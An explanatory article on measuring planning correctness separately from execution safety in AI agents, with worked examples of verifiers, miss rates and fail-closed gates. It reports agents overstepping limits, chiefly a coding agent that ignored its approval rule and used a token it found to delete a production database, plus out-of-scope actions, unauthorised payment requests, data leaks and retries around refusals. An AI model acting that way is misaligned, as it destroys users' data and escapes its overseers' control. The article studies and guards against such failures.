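# Separating Planner from Verifier: Measuring Planning Correctness and Execution Safety in AI Agents

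## What planners, verifiers and executors do in an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The actions may be database queries, file edits, refunds or e-mails. Because the model only produces text requesting an action, a developer can add a component that checks each request and blocks it if it breaks a rule. How well the model chooses and whether any action that took effect broke a safety rule should be measured separately, because the check may stop a bad choice before it does damage, and a model that nearly always finishes its task may break rules along the way.

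In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Leib (2026) relates founder Jeremy Crane's account in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and issued a command that deleted the storage volume holding the production data at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The deletion took about nine seconds, and the disruption lasted about 30 hours, until Railway recovered the data from its backups.

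According to Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, the agent was under a rule against running destructive or irreversible commands without the user's explicit approval. That detail comes from text the agent produced when Crane asked it to explain itself, which is weak evidence about causes. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a model generates an apparent confession from patterns in its training data and from the conversation. The command is better documented because the cloud provider, Railway, published it. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the agent found an access token on the user's machine and sent it with a delete request. Railway's interface accepted the token and ran the deletion at once, as it would have for any engineer's script. The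 token gave account-wide access, the broadest level available. The same deletion made by hand in Railway's dashboard would have waited 48 hours, and Railway has since applied that delay to requests from programs.

The model's instructions contained a rule, but nothing enforced it. A check tested only whether the token was valid, and no component compared the command with the rule before the command ran.

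### From a goal to an action

When a customer asks an online shop's support agent to cancel order A, the software around the model, often called the harness, assembles a prompt from the shop's instructions, a list of the available tools and the conversation so far. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the next steps in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the shop agent works the same way. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text containing a tool's name and arguments. For a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call.

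To cancel order A, the agent might check the customer's identity, look up the order, cancel it, and message the customer. At each step the model works only from the prompt, so the accuracy of its information about the shop depends on the results that earlier calls have added there. Four steps is a short sequence, since a single request to Codex can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

A request to cancel order A is only text until the harness acts on it, so a check can run before the action takes place. Anthropic's documentation for its agent software describes functions that a developer can set to run before a tool does and that can block the call. The model then receives a rejection message instead of the tool's result. It typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed, so a refusal does not necessarily end the run.

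An instruction in the prompt changes what the model is likely to propose but does not control what runs. It may also be lost, since harnesses summarise older messages when a conversation grows too long for the model, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive this. In *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, a programmer's account of his personal AI assistant, Lambert (2026) therefore requires his own approval before any call that would change data can run. The model can only queue such a call, and any tool without an explicit read-only label is treated as one that changes data.

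Lambert believes that a control of this kind would have stopped the PocketOS deletion, but it could have done so only if every route to the database passed through it. The PocketOS agent sent its request directly to the cloud provider with a token it had found on disk, so a gate on the official database tools would never have received the request. Security engineers use the term complete mediation for the requirement that every action pass through the check before it reaches the system. Real products often meet this requirement for some tools but not others. In Codex, Bolin explains, the sandbox (a restricted environment that limits access to files and the network) covers only the product's own command-line tool, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

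### The four roles

The planner, usually a language model, chooses the next action or sequence of actions. Each action it chooses is a proposed action, whether or not it ever runs. The verifier checks proposed actions before they run and can refuse them. The executor carries out the actions the verifier approves, which then become executed actions, with effects on a real system. The evaluator, which can be a program, a model or a person, scores the run afterwards, so it cannot prevent any of the run's actions.

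These roles do not always correspond to separate products. In the PocketOS case, the model inside Cursor was the planner, Cursor's harness and Railway's interface together acted as the executor, and the only verification was a check of the token. An executor can also be a language model. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) allows for executors of this kind, each working out how to accomplish one step of a larger plan. Such an executor makes choices, so for the purposes of checking it is a second planner, and its tool calls are new proposals.

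The verifier and the evaluator are easy to confuse because the same program can fill either role. A script that tests whether an identity check came before a cancellation is a verifier if it runs before the cancellation and can stop it, and an evaluator if it runs on the log afterward. Terminology in the literature is also inconsistent. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review of 38 studies, that researchers use "runtime monitoring" both for systems that only report a violation and for systems that intervene.

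Using a small trusted component to constrain a large untrusted one is an idea much older than language models. In a 1972 planning study on computer security for the US Air Force, James P. Anderson described a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data or a device against what that program is allowed to do. He wanted the monitor to be tamper-proof, to run on every access, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. In 2001 Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture for control systems such as those in aircraft. A complex, high-performance controller normally runs the system, but switching logic hands control to a simple, reliable one while the system can still recover. Anderson's monitor refuses an action, whereas Simplex substitutes another, because an aircraft in flight cannot just stop, though an agent that handles orders usually can.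 For language models, Del Rosario and colleagues describe a plan-then-execute pattern, in which the planner writes the whole plan before an executor works through it. The pattern has an optional verifier, which may be a person, a second language model, a set of rules or a program that analyses the plan. If the verifier is automated, they want it to use a different prompt, persona or model from the planner's so that it is less likely to repeat the planner's mistakes.

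### Before, during and after

A verifier can check the whole plan before execution or check each action as it comes up, while an evaluator examines the record after the run is finished. The timing determines what information is available to the checker and what it can still prevent.

Checking a plan before it runs makes it possible to refuse it before anything irreversible happens, and to see errors in how the steps relate, such as a cancellation placed before the identity check. Completing the plan early also helps protect against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the web pages, e-mails or documents that an agent reads. Del Rosario and colleagues make this advantage central to their case. If the plan is complete before the agent reads any outside text, the hidden instructions cannot add a step to it, although they can still corrupt the content that passes from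 one step to the next.

The drawback is that a complete plan has to exist before the agent acts. In the more common design, ReAct (short for reason and act), the model decides on one action, looks at the result and then decides on the next. This suits the many tasks in which the agent discovers the situation as it goes. The shop agent, for example, has to check whether order A has already left the warehouse. The PocketOS deletion was a response to an obstacle that came up during the work. A reviewer would probably have found no problem in the original plan, and the review would have helped only if the executor had then refused to depart from that plan. Replit, another maker of coding agents, took separation further after its agent deleted a customer's production data in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company was developing a planning-only mode, in which users can work out a strategy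 with the model without touching the live code. This mode protects the code because it has no executor, but for the same reason it can't carry out the plan.

A verifier has better information at the moment of action than beforehand because it can check the call's actual arguments and the current state of the system. However, it cannot assess steps the planner has not yet generated, and a series of actions that look harmless individually may be harmful together.

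Scoring after the agent has finished can draw on the fullest record, including the final state of the database, but it comes too late to prevent harm. It suits audits and benchmarks, the standard test sets researchers use to compare systems.

Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, fifteen apply before execution, eight at the moment of action and six afterwards, while nine have no defined moment. The figure of fifteen somewhat overstates the work on checking plans before execution, because five of those studies translate written requirements into logical formulas without checking any plan, and most of the fifteen need a finite workflow specified beforehand. Seven of the eight studies that work at the moment of action are systems that intervene, and four of the six that work afterwards are benchmarks. The counts are rough. The review is a preprint, and when Dantas and colleagues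 repeated their search in September 2026, they found ten eligible studies that the first search had missed.

### Five things the shop agent might do

Suppose the shop has two safety rules. The agent must check the customer's identity before changing an order, and it may change only that customer's orders. It may read that customer's orders without restriction. The customer wants order A cancelled and nothing else. The planner might propose any of the following plans.

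| Proposed action | Right step towards the goal? | Within the rules? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cancel order A after the identity check | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Cancel order A without the identity check | Yes | No |
| 3. Look up the wrong one of the customer's orders | No | Yes |
| 4. Cancel another customer's order | No | No |
| 5. Cancel the same customer's order B | No | Yes |

The middle column records correctness relative to the user's goal, and the last column records safety relative to the stated rules. All four combinations of yes and no occur, so neither column determines the other.

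Action 2 counts as correct but unsafe because correctness is judged against the goal alone. One could argue that it was also incorrect, since the right next step was the identity check. But then the identity rule would count towards both correctness and safety, and an agent that reliably does what customers want but skips a safeguard would look the same as one that cancels the wrong orders, even though the two faults need different remedies.

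Actions 3 and 5 receive the same pair of answers, but action 5 does more harm. The unnecessary lookup in action 3 takes only a moment, while action 5 cancels order B, which the customer had bought and wanted to keep. A verifier that applied both rules perfectly would still allow the cancellation, so an action can be safe in this sense and still cause harm. The shop could add a third rule that the agent may cancel only the order the customer has named. Action 5 would then be unsafe, and the verifier could block it. But the verifier would need to identify which order the customer meant. If the conversation is the only evidence, the verifier has to interpret it, which is the planner's job, and may make the same errors as the planner. The system's designer decides how much of the goal to write into the rules, so a safety figure means little without the list of rules used to measure it.

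The PocketOS deletion fits either of two rows in the table, depending on which rule is applied. It was incorrect because it was the wrong step for a routine task in a staging environment. It was also unsafe under the agent's instructions, which required the user's approval for destructive commands, so it resembles action 4. But it was permitted under the rule Railway's interface enforced, which required a valid token with sufficient access, so it also resembles action 5.

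## Scoring the chosen action and the executed action separately

Each of the shop agent's five possible plans received two answers, one about the goal and one about the rules. To score a whole system, an evaluator collects both answers for every action the planner proposes and again for every action that runs. The answers for proposed actions measure how well the planner chooses, while those for executed actions measure the combined result of the planner and the verifier.

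### A thousand proposals, before and after the verifier

Suppose the shop logs 1,000 proposed actions. In 750, the planner picks the right step and follows the rules. In 50, it picks the right step but would break a rule, for example by cancelling order A before the identity check. Another 150 are wrong steps that follow the rules, and the last 50 are wrong steps that would break one.

Planning correctness is the share of steps that are right, whether safe or not (800 out of 1,000, or 80%). The unsafe proposal rate, u, is the share of steps that would break a rule (100 out of 1,000, or 10%).

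All 1,000 proposals now go to a verifier that approves 4% of the unsafe ones (its miss rate, m) and blocks 2% of the safe ones (its false-block rate, f).

| | Within the rules | Breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Right step towards the goal | 750 proposed, 735 executed | 50 proposed, 2 executed |
| Wrong step | 150 proposed, 147 executed | 50 proposed, 2 executed |

In total 886 actions run. The verifier blocks 114, of which 96 were unsafe and 18 were safe.

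An unsafe action takes effect only if the planner proposes it and the verifier then admits it, so the two rates multiply:

unsafe execution rate = u × m = 10% × 4% = 0.4%

The amount of good work that survives depends on the verifier's other error:

right and safe executions = right and safe proposals × (1 − f) = 750 × 0.98 = 735

Both lines use averages, but a real verifier may miss one kind of violation more often than another. A cancellation without the identity check looks much like any other cancellation, so a verifier that reads only the request could miss it more often than it misses an attempt to cancel a stranger's order.

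The first formula also assumes complete mediation, meaning that the verifier checks every action before it runs. If 5 of the 100 unsafe proposals reach the system by a route the verifier does not cover, all 5 run, and the verifier misses about 4 of the other 95. The unsafe execution rate more than doubles, to roughly 0.9%. The PocketOS deletion took this kind of route.

An agent usually takes many steps in a run. If one step leads to an unsafe execution with probability um, then n independent steps all avoid one with probability (1 − um)^n, which gives:

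chance of at least one unsafe execution in n steps = 1 − (1 − um)^n

An unsafe execution rate that looks negligible per action can be unacceptable over a whole task. With um at 0.4%, about 18% of 50-step runs contain an unsafe execution. This rises to 55% at 200 steps, which a coding agent can reach on a single request.

The formula is only a first estimate because steps in a real run are not independent. A verifier that fails to recognize a particular unsafe action will miss it each time it comes up, so at the same average violation rate, fewer runs contain violations but those runs contain several. Retries instead increase the share of runs with a violation. If a planner keeps rewording a refused action and each version has an independent 4% chance of getting through, the action will be executed within ten attempts about a third of the time.

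The verifier in this example is also better than some that researchers have measured. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) reports miss rates of 13.4% for a fixed-rule layer and 10.5% for a model judge. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports a false-block rate of 20.4%, which a case-by-case review corrected to 11.1%. With a 10.5% miss rate, the share of 50-step runs in the example that include an unsafe execution rises from 18% to about 41%.

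The rate of unsafe execution also depends on the denominator. Dividing the 4 unsafe executions by the 886 actions that ran gives 0.45%, close to the 0.4% obtained from all proposals. But if the verifier refused 90% of safe proposals instead of 2%, only 94 actions would run, 4 of them unsafe. The rate per executed action would then be above 4%, while the rate per proposal would stay at 0.4%. Both rates are correct, but a reader needs the number of refusals to interpret either.

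Planning correctness has to be measured on the planner's proposals. In the log of executed actions, 737 of 886 steps (83%) are right, but this is three points higher than the planner's score on its proposals because the verifier removed some of its mistakes.

### What a single score hides

A better planner with no verifier would execute more unsafe actions than this system. It proposes the right step 95% of the time and an unsafe step only 2% of the time. Because every proposal runs, 20 of every 1,000 proposals become unsafe executions, five times as many as with the weaker planner and its verifier. About 64% of the better planner's 50-step runs contain at least one unsafe execution.

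The two questions can be combined into one score by counting the proposals that end as correct and safe executions. The gated system scores 73.5% and the ungated one at least 93%, so this score would rank the ungated system well ahead. That ranking may be right for an agent that drafts notes for its user to read, where a violation does little harm and a lost step is annoying, but it probably isn't right for an agent that issues refunds. Any single score depends on how much weight it gives to lost work relative to broken rules, and usually nobody has stated that weight.

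The 73.5% score also doesn't distinguish between the kinds of failure in the remaining 26.5%. In the example, those 265 proposals consist of 114 refusals, 147 wrong but permitted actions and 4 violations. Another system could have the same score with 265 violations. These failures also need different remedies. Halving the verifier's miss rate reduces unsafe executions as much as halving the planner's unsafe proposal rate, but a stricter verifier doesn't help a planner that keeps looking up the wrong order. With the better planner and the same verifier, the unsafe execution rate would be 0.08%, and about 4% of 50-step runs would contain a violation.

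Ordinary task scores can also hide violations, because they count a run as a success regardless of how it reached the result. In *NOMOS* (2026), 52 of the 239 passing runs on retail tasks contained a violation when there was no gate, compared with 11 of 229 when there was a gate.

### When the answer key already contains the rules

The table has four cells only because the evaluator judges whether a step is right by the goal alone. Benchmark designers often mark the agent against a reference answer for each task. If that answer must obey the safety rules, an action that breaks a rule can never match it, so the "right but unsafe" cell is always empty. In the example, the 50 cancellations without an identity check would move to the wrong-and-unsafe cell, and planning correctness would drop from 80% to 75% even though the agent's actions were the same. The unsafe proposal and execution rates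 would not change.

*SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan et al., 2026) uses a scheme of this type for robot planning. It runs a formal plan checker on the plans a language model forms while still reasoning. The checker returns one of three labels. VALID means the plan is safe and reaches the goal. SAFE-BUT-NOT-GOAL means the plan can run and breaks no constraint but stops short of the goal. UNSAFE means the plan violates a requirement of some action or an explicit safety constraint. A plan that reaches the goal by breaking a constraint therefore gets the same label as one that breaks a constraint and achieves nothing.

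The three labels suit their purpose because each calls for a different response: stop and keep the plan, let the model continue, or send back a diagnosis of the error. Merging the two unsafe cells also loses little in their standard benchmarks, where UNSAFE mostly means that an action's preconditions do not hold, as when a plan moves a block that still has another on top of it. Such a plan cannot run, so it cannot reach the goal. This is a planning error more than a danger, so a low UNSAFE rate on these puzzles does not show that an agent will act safely elsewhere. The merged label would lose more in the online shop, where an unsafe action can still succeed, such as cancelling an order without checking the customer's identity.

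Xu and colleagues count only VALID plans in their success rate. Their largest model, with 32 billion parameters, produced VALID plans for 82.8% of 500 problems, with one attempt per problem and no help from the checker. The success rate does not show how many of the other 17.2% broke a requirement and how many merely stopped short. All three labels depend on the task description the checker receives, so a plan that violates a constraint missing from the description can still count as VALID.

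### Requests that never became payments

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, measured both what models requested and what a tool then carried out in the same trials. In one of their examples, a model receives a message saying that a $100 expense claim is approved when it is not. The model can request the payment, take a safe step such as seeking confirmation, or do nothing. Zhu and colleagues call this model the executor, but it has the planner's role.

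The payment tool requires an authorization proof, a set of digital signatures endorsing this action. A fixed program in the tool checks that the signatures are genuine and recent, that they cover the claim and the requested action, and that enough different authorized parties have signed. If any check fails, the tool blocks the action. The program does not use a model, and it cannot look up whether the expense was actually approved.

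The study used 48 programmatically generated tasks and four models. For each model, 240 cases combined a false claim with an invalid proof. GPT-5.4 requested the protected action in 0.8% of these cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super requested it in 52.1%, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%. The tool carried out none of these requests.

The four models score identically on executed actions, but two of them request an unauthorised action more than half the time. The gap between the two scores is too wide for chance to explain. Its 95% interval is about 39 to 65 points for Nemotron and 42 to 66 for Llama, after accounting for the 240 cases coming from only 48 tasks.

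Unlike the request rates, the zeros carry no information about the models behind the gate. Zhu and colleagues point out that the zeros hold by construction. The gate is a program that rejects every invalid proof, it received only invalid proofs, and no request could bypass it. In the formula, m is zero for this rule, so um is zero whatever the value of u. The zeros do confirm that the gate worked as designed on these cases, since any other result would have exposed a bug. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes the effect of such a gate as "an authorization guarantee, not a behavioral guarantee" about the model.

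The request rates were measured, but a request is not always a mistake. Each task had two versions, one with a true claim and one with a false claim, and the model saw the same text in both. It could notice an expired date or the wrong signer in the description of a proof, but it could not detect a faulty signature. So the 52.1% partly measures how readily Nemotron acts on what it is told.

A low request rate can mean that a planner recognizes when the protected action is unjustified, or that it rarely chooses that action at all. Another experiment used 60 tasks and three models, with no tool execution, and varied the information about where a claim came from. Claude Sonnet 5 never chose the protected action in any of the five conditions, whether the claim was true or false. Given an unsigned claim, Llama chose it in 98.3% of false cases and 95.0% of true ones. Neither model could have told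 true unsigned claims from false ones, because the text was identical. If only unsafe requests were counted, Claude would get a perfect score, even though it also declined to act in every case where the action was justified. To measure whether a planner chooses well, an evaluator has to include cases in which the protected action is the right one.

The tasks are synthetic and involve only one kind of decision, so the percentages do not measure how often agents make unauthorised requests in real work. They do show that a system can have a perfect record on executed actions almost regardless of how its planner behaves.

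### Finishing the task and protecting the data

The Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes jointly tested agents on longer and more ordinary work. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) examines whether agents leak or misuse sensitive information while doing what a user asks, when nobody is attacking them. The test gave them 12 office and personal tasks, such as welcoming new employees, handling a refund and booking a flight.

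Each institute built its own test system. Three large models, which the study labels only A, B and C, attempted every task ten times in each system, for a total of 720 runs. A fourth model played the user and afterwards judged each run against a list of yes-or-no criteria. Correctness criteria covered whether the agent had done the task, for example whether it had booked the meeting for the right time. Safety criteria covered how it handled data, for example whether an e-mail to the other company included internal notes. The agents' tool calls went straight to the tools, so the scores reflect what happened without a verifier.

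Baek and colleagues report enough totals to fill in the two-by-two table for whole runs. The counts below cover 60 runs per model on Singapore's six tasks in Singapore's own system. A run counts as correct or safe only if it met every criterion of that type.

| Model | Correct and safe | Correct only | Safe only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 13 | 21 | 16 |
| B | 35 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| C | 14 | 16 | 19 | 11 |

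Model A finished 23 runs correctly but mishandled data in 13 of them. If correctness and safety had been unrelated, about 12 of Model A's runs and 16 or 17 of Model C's would have been both correct and safe. The actual counts were 10 and 14. These numbers are small and pooled over six different tasks, but they provide no evidence that correct runs were more likely to be safe. Model B's only failures were incomplete tasks, and it met every safety criterion in all 60 runs.

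The split between correctness and safety is clearest in a task where a customer asks about a delayed laptop and presses the agent for the supplier's identity and prices, which it may not disclose. In Singapore's system, Models A and C met every correctness criterion in all ten runs, but neither had a fully safe run. Model B was fully safe in all ten runs and fully correct in eight. A benchmark that scored only completion would have ranked B last. Korea's system produced the same pattern on this task, with A and C meeting over 90% of the correctness criteria and under 60% of the safety criteria.

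Scores depend heavily on whether the evaluator counts individual criteria or whole runs. Across the two systems, the models met between 74% and 94% of correctness criteria and between 80% and 100% of safety criteria, but only 15% to 58% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe. As with the 50-step run, a high pass rate on each item still leaves many runs with at least one failure.

An agent that breaks down early has little opportunity to leak anything, so it would be scored as safe in a naive count. Baek and colleagues therefore mark a safety criterion as not applicable when the action it concerns never took place, leave it out of the safety score and report how often this happens. The share was 19.1% for Model C on Korea's tasks in Korea's system. Applying the rule takes some judgement. In one run, the agent was supposed to summarise a set of software issues with the secrets removed,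 but it read only their titles. The judging model classified this as a protective measure, while the human reviewer said that the agent's ability to remove secrets had not been tested. The reviewer's view is more convincing, since the criterion was about editing sensitive text and the agent had never opened any.

The correctness and safety criteria also overlap in places. In a task where the agent passes a customer's details to a delivery partner, one correctness criterion requires a set of fields that includes a masked phone number, and one safety criterion requires the agent to mask the number. An agent that sends the full number could lose a mark on each, so the correctness score partly measures safety.

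Human reviewers checked a tenth of the runs and agreed with the judging model on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. The difference between the two systems is a larger source of uncertainty. On the same six Singapore tasks, Model B was fully correct in 58% of runs in one system and 35% in the other, and fully safe in 100% and 98%, respectively. Its safety result is therefore better supported than its correctness result.

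### Whether better planners make the distinction unnecessary

One could object that this matters only for weak planners. If u is close to zero, then um is too, however poor the verifier, and an agent without a gate is about as safe as an agent with one. The objection has some support, since GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 made almost no unauthorised requests on cases where two other models made them half the time. OpenAI also reports that, in its own evaluations, GPT-6 Astra is less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions.

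Even a low rate of unsafe proposals adds up over a long run. If every step offered the temptation that Zhu and colleagues built into their cases, a model that proposed an unsafe action 0.8% of the time would do so at least once in about a third of 50-step runs. Most steps in real work offer no such temptation, so this is an upper-end illustration. Claude had no failures in the 240 cases, but even if the cases were independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate of about 1.2%. To keep violations to fewer than one in a hundred ungated 50-step runs, u would have to be under about 0.02%, and demonstrating that would take about 15,000 independent proposals with none unsafe.

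A rate measured in one setting also may not carry over to another. In a separate experiment by Zhu and colleagues, Claude requested the protected action in 0% of false cases, but this rose to 40% once a dishonest signer could supply a proof that passed the tool's check. GPT-5.4 was restrained about invalid proofs, yet it was the model that most often broke the rules of a set of cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), according to The Decoder. The institute found no clear link between a model's capability and its rule-breaking. These measures are not comparable with each other, and no single u belongs to a model. On *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of how agents act when a task involves risk, frontier models mostly carried out the request or gathered information when a safe way to fulfil it existed. Those actions were safe only about 90% of the time, which is close to the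 invented shop's 10% unsafe proposal rate.

New models also don't always improve in every respect. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports a September 2026 finding by AISI. In simulations with its cyber safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra took unrequested actions outside its permitted scope more often than two earlier OpenAI models. This finding is compatible with OpenAI's claim of fewer violations overall, because an average over many tests can fall while one kind of violation becomes more common. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

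The objection is partly right, because a better planner changes what the verifier mostly does. At an unsafe proposal rate of 10%, 18 of the 114 refusals in the example fell on safe actions, or about one in six. With the same verifier, about half of all refusals would be mistaken if u were 2%, and about five in six if u were 0.4%. The verifier's error rates would be unchanged, but it would have fewer unsafe actions to catch. Whether it is still worth having then depends on how much damage one violation can do and how much work a mistaken refusal creates.

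## How a verifier stops an unsafe action before it runs

The shop's verifier allowed 4% of unsafe proposals and blocked 2% of safe ones. These error rates depend on where it gets its facts, which rules it applies and what it does when it cannot reach an answer. The easiest verifiers to examine use fixed rules or a symbolic model, which is an explicit description of objects, their properties and the effects of actions. Such a verifier always returns the same decision for the same request and facts, and a person can look up the rule behind it.

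### One request through the gate

When the planner requests to cancel order A, the verifier first converts the request into a fixed form consisting of a tool name and an order number. If the tool is unknown or the number is missing, the verifier rejects the request because it has nothing to test. The fixed form also leaves out any text the planner wrote around the call, so a claim that the customer has already proved her identity cannot affect the decision.

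The verifier then looks up the facts its rules depend on: whether this session includes a completed identity check, which customer the check identified, and who owns order A. It reads them from the shop's login system and order database, which the planner cannot edit. If the request had an "identity checked" field, a planner that had skipped the check could still fill it in.

*PowerLens* (2026), a system that uses a language model to adjust a phone's power settings, shows how much the user's situation can matter to a verifier. When prompts told the model to switch services off regardless of the consequences, 24.5% of its settings broke a safety constraint. Rules that apply in every situation cut this to 7.9%, and rules that depend on what the user is doing cut it further, to 1.6%. One of the situation-dependent rules lets the model restrict GPS while the user is reading indoors but not while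 navigating. The request is the same in both situations, so a verifier that checked only the request would get one of them wrong.

With the facts in hand, the verifier tests each rule and returns a decision. For the shop's two rules, the whole procedure fits in a few lines:

```
decide(request):
    try, for at most 2 seconds:
        call = fixed_form(request)
        if call is malformed or names an unknown tool:
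            REFUSE "request not recognised"
        if call only reads an order:
            ADMIT                      # neither rule limits reading
        session = login_system.lookup(this conversation)
        if session has no completed identity check:
            REFUSE "check the customer's identity first"
        order = order_database.lookup(call.order_number)
        if order has no recorded owner:
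            ESCALATE to a member of staff
        if order.owner is not session.customer:
            REFUSE "order belongs to another customer"
        ADMIT
    on any error or timeout:
        REFUSE "the check did not finish"
```

The five actions the planner might propose then have these outcomes:

| Proposed action | Identity check on record? | Customer's own order? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
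| 1. Cancel order A after the identity check | Yes | Yes | Admit |
| 2. Cancel order A without the identity check | No | Not reached | Refuse: check identity first |
| 3. Look up the wrong one of the customer's orders | Not needed | Not needed | Admit |
| 4. Cancel another customer's order | Yes | No | Refuse: another customer's order |
| 5. Cancel the same customer's order B | Yes | Yes | Admit |

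Actions 1 and 5 produce identical rows because neither rule refers to what the customer asked for. The gate would also let the agent read another customer's order, since the shop has no rule against it.

The reasons matter because the two refusals call for different responses. After the verifier refuses action 2, the planner can run the identity check and propose the cancellation again. Nothing can make action 4 acceptable, so the planner should drop it.

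Action 2 breaks a rule about the order of events, which a verifier can test only if it has a record of earlier steps. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, a system with a small language for writing such rules. Agent-C translates the rules into logical formulas and enforces them while the model is generating its tool call, rather than rejecting a finished call. The paper reports 100% conformance with the rules across several benchmarks.

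### When the check cannot reach an answer

A verifier sometimes lacks the evidence to admit or refuse an action. It can then escalate the decision to a person or another system with more information, or abstain by giving no verdict. If it abstains, something else has to determine whether the action runs, and designs handle this differently.

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) studies a verifier for shell commands, the typed instructions a coding agent uses to operate a computer. When the verifier abstains, the command runs, at most with a warning. For edits to code files, Althoubi's tool does the opposite and refuses any edit it cannot place with confidence. *VReAct* (2026) combines fixed checks with an optional language model as judge. In its pilot of 47 runs on ten questions, the fixed checks made eight of the nine corrections, but that is too small a sample to establish how often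 a judge is needed.

Missing facts are a common reason for uncertainty. Many databases and planning programs treat unrecorded facts as false. If no record lists a bowl as metal, a rule against metal in the microwave does not apply to it, and the robot may heat it. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents VIRF, a system for kitchen robots that avoids this problem by using a logic that treats unrecorded facts as unknown. VIRF labels each plan safe, unsafe or unknown. If the label is unknown, VIRF asks the user for the missing fact, adds the answer to its records and checks the plan again. If no plan passes within a fixed number of rounds, VIRF rejects the task.

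A check can also crash or run out of time. The gate fails closed if it then refuses the action, and fails open if it lets the action run. Suppose the shop's check fails to finish on a random 1% of its 1,000 proposals. If the gate fails open, about five unsafe actions run instead of four. If it fails closed, it blocks about 27 safe actions instead of 18. Failing closed therefore prevents about one violation but refuses about nine more safe actions. That is usually a good trade when the agent can retry a refused cancellation a moment later but the shop cannot easily undo a wrong one.

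The case for failing closed is stronger in practice because verifier failures are rarely random. A request that crashes the check once will probably crash it every time. If the gate fails open, anyone who finds such a request can get past every rule, and a surge of requests that overloads the verifier would switch off all the rules just when the agent is most active.

Wu and colleagues chose a logic in which the reasoning program is guaranteed to finish, since a verifier stuck in an endless loop never returns a verdict. But that guarantee does not limit how long the program takes. VIRF needs one to two seconds to check a single step, and a more complicated scene could take longer, so a verifier like this still needs a time limit and a default for when time runs out.

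Refusing an action is a safe default only if it is safe to leave things as they are. If a kitchen robot's verifier times out on a request to turn off the stove, blocking the action leaves the stove on. For actions like this, the designer can choose in advance a simple fallback that does not depend on the check. Sha's Simplex architecture provides this kind of fallback for aircraft.

### Commands that cannot run and edits in the wrong place

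Althoubi's verifier checks only whether the computer can carry out an action as written. His main concern is the silent failure, in which an action affects the wrong target without producing an error message. If a command uses an option that does not exist, the agent usually receives an error and can try again. But if an agent tries to replace lines 10 to 15 of a file after someone has added a line at the top, the edit succeeds and overwrites the wrong lines.

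Althoubi built a test set of 9,930 shell commands covering 482 installed programs. One fifth are valid commands from a public collection of cheatsheets. The rest are split equally among four kinds of error: a nonexistent program, broken syntax, a nonexistent long option, and a nonexistent short option. The verifier looks up the program, has the shell parse the command without running it, and compares the options with a list extracted from the program's help text and manual.

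| Checks in use | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Program exists | 25.5% | 0% |
| Program exists, syntax | 50.0% | 0% |
| Program exists, syntax, all options | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| Same, but abstaining on ambiguous options | 95.8% | 7.0% |

The program and syntax checks produce no false alarms because they test exactly the property they are meant to detect. For example, the shell's own parser defines valid syntax. However, Althoubi used the same two tests to confirm that the commands in these groups were invalid, so the verifier had to catch all of them. The 50% figure also follows from the design, because these errors make up two of the four equal groups. The same two checks would protect an agent much less if it rarely invented a program but often misremembered an option.

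All 198 false alarms came from real options that were missing from the extracted list. The most ambiguous options have a single dash followed by several letters, which may be one option or several run together. When the verifier abstains on these, its false alarms drop from 10.0% to 7.0% of valid commands, and it still catches 95.8% of invalid ones. The catch rate doesn't fall because none of the invalid commands in this test has an error of that form, but in real use the verifier would let such an error through.

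The test set contains four invalid commands for every valid one, which is probably far from the ratio an agent produces. If 2% of an agent's commands were invalid, the abstaining verifier would correctly flag about 19 of every 1,000 and wrongly flag about 69. Althoubi has little evidence from real agents. He checked 42 commands from one of Anthropic's Claude models, and all were valid, which is compatible with a true error rate from zero to about 7%.

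For real use, Althoubi proposes blocking a command only when the program or syntax check fails, and issuing a warning when an option looks wrong. This makes sense if most alerts about options are false alarms. It almost eliminates wrong blocks, though the parser can still reject an incomplete fragment and the lookup can miss a user-defined shortcut. But every command with a nonexistent option now runs, with a warning at most.

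The code-edit experiment used 640 edits to 224 Python files. Althoubi set the correct result of each edit in advance, wrote the edit in several formats, and then changed the file's indentation or shifted its lines. After a one-line shift, edits addressed by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of the files. Edits addressed by function name went wrong 12.7% of the time even in unchanged files, because some files contain two functions with the same name.

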